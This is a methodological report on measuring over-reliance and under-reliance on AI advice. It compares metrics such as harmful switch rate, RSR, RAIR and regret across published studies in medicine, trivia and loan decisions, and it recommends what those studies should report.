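Suppose a rubric for a letter to a patient has ten points. The writer's first draft covers six, the AI's draft seven and the final letter eight. If the final letter gained three points over the first draft and lost one, the lost point is the equivalent of a harmful switch. The net gain of two would hide this loss, even if the lost point was a warning about a drug interaction. If the two drafts together covered nine points, regret is nine minus the final letter's eight, or one point. But nine may not be the right maximum, because a short letter may not have room for all nine points, and the writer may think of one that was in neither draft.

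A rubric also misses whatever its authors didn't list. In the user study in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), extensive use of a language model led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on the question. In a separate test on essays from 2021, models told to correct only the grammar still changed the meaning significantly. An essay could therefore score higher on a rubric for grammar and structure even if it no longer expressed the writer's opinion. Whether that is harm depends on what the writer wanted to say, so the researcher would have to ask the writer.

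Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest measuring how much of the AI's text people adopt, for example by counting the edits between drafts or comparing the drafts' meaning. This needs a baseline, because two people writing about the same problem will share some words anyway. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), participants wrote advice about a dilemma after talking to a chatbot, and the researchers compared each text with that chatbot's messages and with a matched set of other messages. The texts shared more words with the messages from the participant's own chatbot. This comparison gives good evidence of influence without needing a moment when people accept the AI's output, but it doesn't distinguish good influence from bad.

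Short free-text answers are easier to handle, because experts can judge whether two of them mean the same thing, but it can still be hard to say what the AI's answer was. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 radiologists to type a diagnosis for each of 20 cases. Some worked alone. Others saw a single diagnosis from GPT-4, a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis, or a ranked list of five. The first diagnosis on the list was right in 65% of cases, and the list included the right diagnosis in 80%. Whether the AI was right in the three cases that make up the difference depends on whether its answer is taken to be the first diagnosis or the whole list.

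The researchers used the first diagnosis on the list to measure acceptance. When it was wrong, radiologists gave the same diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was right. The rate was 25% to 31% with a single diagnosis and 30% with a step-by-step argument. This is weaker evidence against lists than the gap suggests, because the AI was wrong in only seven cases with lists, five with single diagnoses and four with step-by-step arguments, and they were not all the same cases. Some radiologists would also have made the same mistakes without the AI.

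### Planting errors

A researcher can also put known errors into the AI's text and count how many remain in the person's final version. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) lists useful examples of such errors, although its reviewers were AI models. One changes a speed-up of 2.25 times to 2.5 times in the abstract but not in the results. Another changes the claim that a method "performs comparably" to earlier ones, so that it "consistently surpasses" them. Others reverse a trend or contradict a figure.

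Suppose researchers insert 20 errors into the AI's output and seven survive. The 35% survival rate corresponds to how often a person accepts wrong AI answers, not to the harmful switch rate, because she may never have known the correct facts. A quiz beforehand could separate the two. If she knew 12 of the facts and three of the errors about them survived, she gave up right answers in 3 of 12 cases, which is comparable to 100% minus RSR. But a quiz on the same 20 facts would also warn her where to look for errors.

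A study that reports the survival rate of errors should also count the correct statements that the person removed. Otherwise, someone who deletes the whole text gets a perfect score. Regret is then the number of surviving errors plus the number of correct statements removed, ideally weighted by importance.

The survival rate of an error also depends on its type, so the rate for one kind is a poor guide to the rate for another. A careful reader can catch a number that contradicts a table on the next page. If a false number is consistent with the rest of the text, she has to look it up to catch it, and by the rational benchmark she may have had no reason to.

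### Tracking single claims

Natural errors avoid this problem, but someone has to find them. *HalluHard* (2026), a test of how often chatbots make things up, splits answers about law, research and medical guidelines into single claims. It checks whether each claim's reference is correct and supports the claim. Code doesn't divide up this way, so *HalluHard* evaluates each coding answer as a whole.

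Measuring reliance also requires recording what the person did with each claim. *EJAI* (2026), a study of an AI tool for debates about data centres, sorts people's responses into claims they accepted without checking, claims they checked, and claims they doubted but didn't check. A separate tag records whether the claim came from the AI or from the person's own reading. These records are more informative than the final answer alone, because a person who checks a true claim and one who accepts it without checking end up with the same answer.

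Checking the claims in conversations is a lot of work. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found 12,681 checkable claims in 1,500 conversations, with a median of seven per conversation. Claims from the same conversation aren't independent, just as several answers from one person aren't.

At the level of individual claims, a harmful switch occurs when a person gives up a true belief for a false one. Most claims in a chat are new to the user, so many false claims that she accepts would not count because they replace no earlier belief. Regret is even harder to measure, because missing six trivial facts may matter less than missing one important one. A broader argument can also persuade people who stay sceptical of its individual claims, as in earlier work cited in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026).

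### A quiz contest with two AI teammates

The definitions can be hard to apply in a more realistic setting, even when answers are short and the first guess is recorded. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two trivia tournaments with 16 AI systems and 23 experienced players in nine teams. On "bonus" questions, the players conferred and agreed on a guess. They then saw answers from two AI teammates, with confidence scores and explanations, and could keep their guess, adopt an AI's answer or give a new one. The researchers recorded 1,440 of these decisions.

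| Who was right | Share |
|---|---|
| Players' first guess | 42.8% |
| One of the two AIs, picked at random | 59.4% |
| At least one AI | 77.6% |
| Players or at least one AI | 81.2% |
| Final answer | 81.7% |

Best-answer regret was therefore −0.5 points. Teams found a right answer that nobody had offered at first slightly more often than they chose a wrong answer when somebody had offered the right one. Some of the newly found answers may have come from the AIs' explanations, which could mention the right answer even when the AI's own guess was wrong. Software graded the AIs' answers while human judges graded the teams', so grading may also explain a small part of the difference.

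Gor and colleagues report under-reliance of 3.9% and over-reliance of 1.7%. They cite Schemmer and colleagues for both, but their definitions are different:

- *Under-reliance*: of the cases where the first guess was wrong and the right answer appeared anywhere in either AI's output, the share in which the team did not switch.
- *Over-reliance*: of the cases where the first guess was right and at least one AI was wrong, the share in which the team switched.

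A team that switches from one wrong answer to another has not under-relied by this definition, although RAIR would count the switch as a failure. The over-reliance formula includes cases where one AI was wrong but the other agreed with the team's correct answer. Teams have little reason to switch in those cases, so including them lowers the rate. RSR would include only cases where the advice was wrong.

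The reported figures don't fit the formulas either. The rates' denominators, 998 and 666, add up to more than the 1,440 decisions, and each is larger than the corresponding number of first guesses (about 824 wrong and 616 right). The paper's breakdown is more useful than its headline rates. When the first guess was right and neither AI agreed with it, teams switched in 12.9% of cases, or about 8 of 62. That is the closest figure to 100% minus RSR and more than seven times the headline rate.

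The overall 3.9% also combines two groups with very different rates. Teams with no first guess, or an unsure one, account for 820 of the 998 cases, and they failed to switch only 1.1% of the time. Confident teams failed to switch 16.9% of the time. The low overall rate therefore mostly shows that people without a confident answer will accept one, so it is a poor test of whether they can recognise good advice.

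About half of the missed help came from 31 cases in which one AI had confirmed the team's wrong guess. Teams kept the wrong answer in 64.5% of these cases. Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias. That may be part of the explanation, but two of the three available answers agreed, so teams may also have been following the majority, which is often sensible.

### Delegating before seeing the answer

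People often have to decide whether to use an AI agent before they see what it will do, so there is no first answer and no advice to accept. The same tournaments included "tossup" questions, which an AI teammate could answer on its own unless its team had muted it. A wrong answer could lose the team points. Eight of the nine teams earned more by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs on. The researchers estimate that the teams captured 79% of the gain possible if they had known in advance which questions each AI would get wrong. This is impressive because the measure, like best-answer regret, compares people with perfect hindsight.

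Researchers can also measure reliance by asking people what they would pay to use the AI. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. One, three or five of the attempts failed, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams with their own prompts, earning $0.50 for each success. A random price decided whether they could buy, and buyers paid that price rather than their bid, which gave participants a reason to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

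| Failures seen | Average bid | Implied chance of success | Success rate seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $0.27 | 54% | 90% |
| 3 in 10 | $0.24 | 48% | 70% |
| 5 in 10 | $0.21 | 42% | 50% |

The implied chance is the bid divided by the reward, assuming people neither seek nor avoid risk. It fell by only 12 points while the success rate people had seen fell by 40. The low bids may not show under-reliance, because participants had to write the prompts themselves and may have doubted their own ability more than the tool's. To judge the bids, we would need to compare them with how often people's own prompts worked.

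The researchers expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, since a tool that fails at simple things seems unpredictable. Average bids were $0.23 after easy failures and $0.25 after hard ones, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.16). This is mild evidence that people judge an AI more by how many errors it makes than by which tasks it gets wrong. If people delegate this way, they will struggle with AI systems that are good at some hard tasks and bad at some easy ones.

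### An AI assistant during a medical consultation

Some tools give advice continuously, so there is no natural point at which to ask for a first answer. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) uses a design that avoids this problem. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, using cases the researchers had chosen for their difficulty. In 140 consultations, selected at random, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. In the other 120, the assistant also ran, but the doctors couldn't see it.

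The hidden suggestions show how often doctors make the same mistake as the AI without its influence. In consultations where the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first-choice diagnosis matched its suggestion in 29 of 51 (57%) when the doctor could see it and in 19 of 47 (40%) when it was hidden. Without this comparison, a reader might have attributed all 29 matches to the AI's influence. After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, the gap was 17 percentage points, with a plausible range of −3 to 37 (p = 0.09), so the study suggests over-reliance but does not establish it.

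A match with a wrong suggestion isn't necessarily harm, because the doctor might otherwise have made a different mistake. The published counts allow a rough estimate of the harm if we assume that the researchers recorded a match whenever the AI and the doctor's first choice were both right. When the AI was wrong, doctors would then have been right in 14 of 47 consultations (30%) without visible advice and in 6 of 51 (12%) with it. That drop would be more worrying than the headline comparison, though it is based on only 20 right answers.

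The comparison also has a weakness. The assistant suggested questions for the doctors to ask, so seeing its suggestions could change the conversation and therefore what it suggested later. The hidden version's advice was not exactly what the same doctor would have seen.

Overall, the assistant seems to have helped. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and the right one was among them in 74.6% of consultations with visible advice and 62.3% without (adjusted figures, p = 0.01). For the first diagnosis alone, the figures were 57.0% and 47.8%, and the difference was not significant. A doctor can do better on the three-diagnosis measure by adding the AI's suggestion as a third possibility, without giving up her own answer. The over-reliance measure uses only the first diagnosis, so this study measures benefit and risk on different sets of answers. One author is affiliated with the company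 that makes the assistant.

### Longer use

All these studies examine single decisions or short sessions. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish over-reliance, a failure of judgment on a particular occasion, from *overdependence*, a pattern of letting the AI replace one's own judgment and learning. Someone can become dependent on an AI that is nearly always right while making few mistakes.

One proposal is to judge reliance by outcomes, such as whether the user reached her goal, and to wait days or weeks when the consequences take time. Under this proposal, a person over-relies if she relies on the AI and doesn't get the outcome she wanted. She under-relies if she doesn't use the AI and fails, when using it would have succeeded. The definition of over-reliance needs a similar condition, that she would have succeeded without relying on the AI. Without it, a patient who follows excellent advice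 and is unlucky would count as over-reliant.

Measures based on first answers can also be misleading over time, because long use of AI may change those answers. Suppose the person in the invented example loses some of her skill, so that after a year she is right in only 50 of the 200 cases that the AI gets wrong, instead of 100. Everything else about her behaviour stays the same.

| | At the start | A year later |
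|---|---|---|
| Harmful switches | 50 | 30 |
| Best-answer regret | 12% | 9.5% |
| RSR | 60% | 60% |
| Acceptance of wrong AI answers | 65% | 77.5% |
| Team accuracy | 78% | 75.5% |

She has fewer right answers to switch away from, so harmful switches fall. Regret also falls, because best-answer accuracy has dropped from 90% to 85%. By either measure her reliance has improved, although she has become worse at the task and the team makes more mistakes.

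AI-induced harm has the same problem. If we compare her decisions with what she would decide today without the AI, we miss the skill she has lost, so we would have to compare them with what she would have decided if she had never used it. This requires regular tests without the AI and a comparison group that has always worked without it. The tests should also use new cases, as in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, where participants ended with a new dilemma and no chatbot.

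## Why scores from different studies are hard to compare

A person's scores can change while her response to advice stays the same, for example when she loses skill or when the AI's error rate changes. The better AI from the discussion of harmful switches is wrong in only 50 of the 700 cases that the person gets right, instead of 100. This raises the number of cases in which both are right from 600 to 650, but she treats each kind of case as before.

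| | Original AI | Improved AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 80% | 85% |
| Team accuracy | 78% | 79.9% |
| Harmful switch rate | 5% | 3.1% |
| Best-answer regret | 12% | 10.1% |
| Acceptance of wrong AI answers | 65% | 73.3% |
| RSR | 60% | 60% |
| RAIR | 60% | 60% |

She seems to have become better at using advice if judged by harmful switches or regret, but worse if judged by how often she accepts wrong answers, because she now shares two-thirds of the AI's remaining errors, up from half. Only RSR and RAIR correctly show no change, since each covers a single kind of case.

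The same arithmetic casts doubt on a recent explanation of why teams fail to beat the AI. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, analysed seven sets of clinical decisions. In four of them, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and clinicians who kept their own answer when the AI disagreed were wrong more often than right. The paper calls this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI erodes people's ability to correct it. But people who overrule an AI are right less often as it improves, even if they don't change. In the example, the person rightly keeps her own answer 60 times and wrongly keeps it 80 times, and with the improved AI the counts are 30 and 80. The radiologists who read knee scans, one of the four groups, kept 202 of the 223 right answers that the AI contradicted, so there is little sign that the AI had eroded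 their ability to correct it. They were wrong more often than right when they overruled it because they also refused 238 of its 284 corrections.

### Planted errors and reweighting

Researchers often raise the AI's error rate, as in the hotel-review study, to get enough wrong advice to study. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) asked 121 people to decide on 12 loan applications. Their model was 85% accurate, but they chose applications so that it was wrong on four of the 12, more than double its usual error rate.

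At work, the AI raises the accuracy of the person in the example from 70% to 78%. Suppose a researcher tests her on 500 cases that the AI gets right and 500 that it gets wrong, all drawn from her normal work. Her accuracy would be 62.5% alone and 61.9% with the AI, so the AI would look slightly harmful.

Reweighting corrects this. The researcher calculates each rate separately for right and wrong advice, then weights the two results by how often each kind of advice occurs in practice. For the harmful switch rate at work, this gives (80% × 1.25%) + (20% × 20%) = 5%.

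| | AI right | AI wrong | Test with 50% errors | Work with 20% errors | Work with 5% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 75% | 50% | 62.5% | 70% | 73.8% |
| Team accuracy | 88.75% | 35% | 61.9% | 78% | 86.1% |
| Harmful switch rate | 1.25% | 20% | 10.6% | 5% | 2.2% |
| Best-answer regret | 11.25% | 15% | 13.1% | 12% | 11.4% |

The same method works on published results. In the mammography experiment, where 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong, the inexperienced radiologists' overall accuracy was about 62%. If 1 in 20 had been wrong, it would have been about 77%.

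Reweighting assumes that the AI's errors in the test resemble its errors in real work. This assumption fails when researchers select cases by something other than whether the AI was right. Xu and colleagues tested AI assistance on the 122 questions their model was least confident about. The model was wrong on 62% of these, compared with 31% in their main test. Reweighting the results to a 31% error rate would not make them representative, because even the questions the model got right were unusually hard.

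The method also assumes that people respond to wrong advice the same way however often they get it, and they probably don't. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* describes an experiment in which people searched images for target letters, with boxes from a mock model marking possible targets. When the boxes were more accurate, people were faster and made fewer errors overall. But they were more likely to be fooled by a box around the wrong letter, apparently because they had stopped checking carefully.

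Research on automation suggests that people rely on a system more as it becomes more reliable, though according to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, their reliance rises less than the improvement warrants. Schoeffer and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which people quickly came to over-rely on very reliable automation. These accounts disagree about whether people rely on a good system too much or too little, but both imply that a test with many planted errors will underestimate how often people accept a wrong answer at work. If the person in the example gave way to wrong advice 60% of the time when only 5% of the AI's answers were wrong, her harmful switch rate would be 2.7%, not 2.2%. Researchers can check for this effect by varying the AI's error rate between groups.

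### The range of accuracy for a given rate of following the AI

Some papers define reliance as the share of all the AI's answers that people follow, including those they would have given anyway. On yes/no questions, this share limits how accurate a team can be, and the limits depend on the AI's accuracy. Each wrong AI answer that people overrule adds a right answer, and each right one they overrule removes one:

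team accuracy = AI accuracy + wrong answers overruled − right answers overruled

Jakubik and colleagues give the example of an AI that is right in 66.7% of all cases. People follow its answers in 66.7% of all cases too. Depending on which answers they overrule, the human-AI team can be right in anywhere from 33.3% to 100% of all cases.

If people follow the same AI in 90% of cases, they overrule it in only 10%, so their accuracy must be between 66.7% − 10% = 56.7% and 66.7% + 10% = 76.7%. The paper gives this range as 43.3% to 77.7%, which must be a mistake. The general formula that Schoeffer and colleagues published later gives the correct range.

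They also show that the same rate of following can make it possible to beat one AI but not another. People can beat an AI that is right 70% of the time only if they follow it in more than 40% of cases. For an AI that is right 90% of the time, they must follow it in more than 80%. People who follow 60% of the advice could therefore beat the weaker AI but not the stronger one, because they would overrule the stronger AI four times as often as it is wrong.

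Jakubik and colleagues expected real teams to land near the middle of the range, which assumes that people have some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. In their example, the middle is 66.7%, while people who overruled a random third of the answers would average only 55.6%.

### Same error rate, different errors

The kind of error an AI makes can matter even when the number of errors is the same. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 lay people in the United Kingdom to diagnose fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever from ten symptoms. Each participant judged 60 cases with each of two AI models, answering before and after seeing the model's advice. One model was trained on equal numbers of each disease, while about 90% of the other's training cases were dengue, which is known as *class imbalance*. The models were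 right on 81.9% and 73.2% of a common test set, respectively, but the researchers chose the study's cases so that each model gave 30 right and 30 wrong answers.

| | Balanced training data | Mostly dengue |
|---|---|---|
| RSR | 58% | 75% |
| RAIR | 55% | 12% |

With the balanced model, the two scores add up to 113%, so people could tell right advice from wrong to some extent. With the model biased towards dengue, they add up to 87%, which is worse than settling disagreements at random. The researchers suggest that some people noticed the bias and stopped following the model's advice even when it was right.

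Another possible explanation is that the test cases did not match what the researchers told participants about how common the diseases were. They described dengue as "very rare", with only six locally acquired cases in Europe, but even the balanced set contained an equal mix of the three diseases. A participant who rejected a dengue diagnosis because the disease is so rare was reasoning well, but doing so lowered her RAIR whenever the fictitious patient did have dengue. The two models also had different sets of patients, so the gap in scores may partly reflect how hard the cases were.

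The study also examined *base-rate neglect*, the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is. Before seeing advice, participants chose dengue less often than a cold, as they should have. But they chose influenza about as often as a cold, although the instructions described colds as more common. Advice from the dengue-heavy model worsened the neglect, doubling the odds that people would choose dengue over a cold relative to the effect of the balanced model's advice. As the session went on, people using the dengue-heavy model also chose dengue more often before seeing the advice for each case, while those using the balanced model chose it less often.

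In the two-step protocol, a person's first answers late in the session already reflect what they have picked up from the AI. A study with 60 cases per person could therefore give different scores from one with 10, even with the same people and the same AI.

The experiment also shows why reweighting needs an error rate from the right mix of cases. The common test set had roughly equal numbers of the three diseases. If the dengue-heavy model got nearly all the dengue cases right, it must have been right on only about 60% of the others to average 73.2%. A European clinic with almost no dengue patients should expect accuracy close to 60%.

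### Regret and overreliance in a simulation

Two measures can also rank the same set of situations differently. In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, Biswas (2026) simulated populations of 400 users. At every step, each user solves a task alone, accepts the AI's answer unchecked, or checks it, and then updates its estimate of how good the AI is.

Overreliance in this model is the average error that users accept without checking, counting a wrong answer as 1 and a partly right one as ½. Regret is the utility lost compared with an "oracle" that always takes the action with the highest expected utility after subtracting effort. The oracle knows how likely each action is to succeed but not how it will turn out. This regret is therefore closer to the shortfall from the rational benchmark than to best-answer regret.

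| AI | Tasks | Overreliance | Regret | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Easy | 0.032 | 0.148 | 93.2% |
| Good | Hard | 0.119 | 0.441 | 84.3% |
| Poor | Easy | 0.071 | 0.061 | 81.6% |
| Poor | Hard | 0.280 | 0.167 | 51.9% |

On hard tasks, the poor AI led to more overreliance and the good AI to more regret. Biswas's explanation is that users of the good AI rarely relied on themselves when they should have. Users of the poor AI accepted more errors, but they would have done badly alone too, so relying on the AI hurt their results less.

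The distinction between overreliance and regret is sound. If the AI is right 80% of the time, partly right 10% and wrong 10%, and accepting its answers unchecked is the best choice, overreliance is 0.15 and regret is zero. But the figure of 0.441 is hard to accept. Those users were right 84.3% of the time, so perfect answers could have raised their average score by at most 0.157. The remaining 0.28 would have to come from the penalty for effort, but the model's default settings subtract at most 0.2 for checking an answer.

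Scores in the simulation also depended on what users saw others do. With the poor AI on hard tasks, overreliance rose from 0.30 to 0.52 as the simulation gave more weight to seeing others accept answers unchecked. If real people behave similarly, the same person may score differently when working alone in a laboratory than in an office.

### Sampling error

Many differences between studies could also be due to chance. An RSR of 60% based on 100 cases has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. In the invented example, it takes 1,000 decisions to get 100 such cases. A participant who makes 20 decisions will have about two, so her RSR can usually be only 0%, 50% or 100%. About one participant in eight will have none, and so no RSR.

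To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in RSR from 60% to 70%, each group would need about 350 relevant cases, or 175 participants with 20 cases each. Planting errors in the AI's answers makes more of the cases relevant, but it also makes the error rate less realistic. In the test where half the AI's answers were wrong, 250 of the person's 1,000 decisions would count towards RSR, instead of 100.

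Scores also depend on how researchers combine participants' results. Suppose the AI contradicts one right answer from one participant, who keeps it, and nine from another, who keeps four. The average of their two scores is 72%, but together they kept five of ten right answers, or 50%. A paper should state which figure it reports.

Like McNemar's test, the margin of 10 points is valid only if the cases are independent, and cases from the same person aren't. A standard correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of cases per person and *r* is the correlation between two cases from the same person. With a correlation of 0.3, the margin is about 11 points for 100 cases from 50 people and about 25 points for 100 cases from five people.

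Answers to the same question aren't independent either, since some errors are much easier to spot than others. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on tests of practical skill. A person's score on these tests depends heavily on which tasks they get, so a dependable score needs many tasks. Several questions about one case, such as the same patient, are better treated as a single unit.

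In the loan experiment, 121 people each saw the same four wrong recommendations, giving 484 responses to only four AI errors. Suppose 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% of people caught these errors, an average of 60%. Recruiting thousands more participants would make those four percentages very precise. But if the four errors are a sample of those the AI could make, the average for all such errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 100%.

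### Who takes part, and with what AI

Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used people with no special knowledge of the task, mainly crowd-workers. This affects how relevant the scores are to professionals. It also affects the scores themselves, because novices start with fewer right answers that they could change to wrong ones after seeing the AI's advice.

Seven of the 22 studies simulated the AI. In a simulation, the researcher decides how often the AI is wrong and in which cases, so any measure that depends on the error rate partly reflects those choices.

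The studies also reported different measures. Sixteen reported accuracy, 13 some form of over-reliance, and eight some form of under-reliance. Only nine reported both RSR and RAIR, and even measures with the same name can have different denominators. By Raees and Papangelis's count, interventions improved appropriate reliance in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. This tally is weak evidence about which interventions work because the studies differ so much in their participants, AI systems and measures.

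### What a study should publish

Nearly all of these differences would be easier to handle if papers gave the number of decisions in each of the eight patterns of right and wrong answers. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi do this for all seven of their datasets. Readers can use these counts to calculate measures that the paper doesn't report, as this report does for four of the datasets.

| Task | Decisions | Harmful switch rate | RSR | RAIR | Best-answer regret |
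|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 1,548 | 2.1% | 91% | 16% | 17.4% |
| Heart ECGs | 840 | 1.4% | 86% | 41% | 13.5% |
| Spinal X-rays | 288 | 7.3% | 90% | 81% | 6.9% |
| Colorectal endoscopy | 10,580 | 6.7% | 64% | 77% | 6.8% |

The orthopaedists who read the X-rays had the highest harmful switch rate of the four groups, but they resisted wrong advice about as well as the radiologists. In 16 of their 21 harmful switches, they gave up a correct answer that the AI had also given. Readers could not have seen this from the accuracy of the clinicians, the AI and the team alone.

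Full counts also help readers spot problems. The X-ray counts add up to 288, but seven orthopaedists reading 12 images once each would make only 84 decisions. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which affects how much readers can trust the percentages.

Studies therefore need to report at least the full table of eight patterns for each group. Readers can use those eight numbers to calculate the switch rates, RSR, RAIR, best-answer accuracy and best-answer regret. For yes/no questions, they can also calculate the acceptance rates and the reliance level. For questions with three or more options, they also need to know how often a wrong final answer matched the AI's. If a study also reports the AI's error rate in normal use, readers can reweight the results. To estimate sampling error, readers need the same table for each person and each case, which researchers can provide as a data file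 with one row per decision. Measuring AI-induced harm also requires a group that works without the AI, and calculating the rational benchmark requires a record of what people knew.
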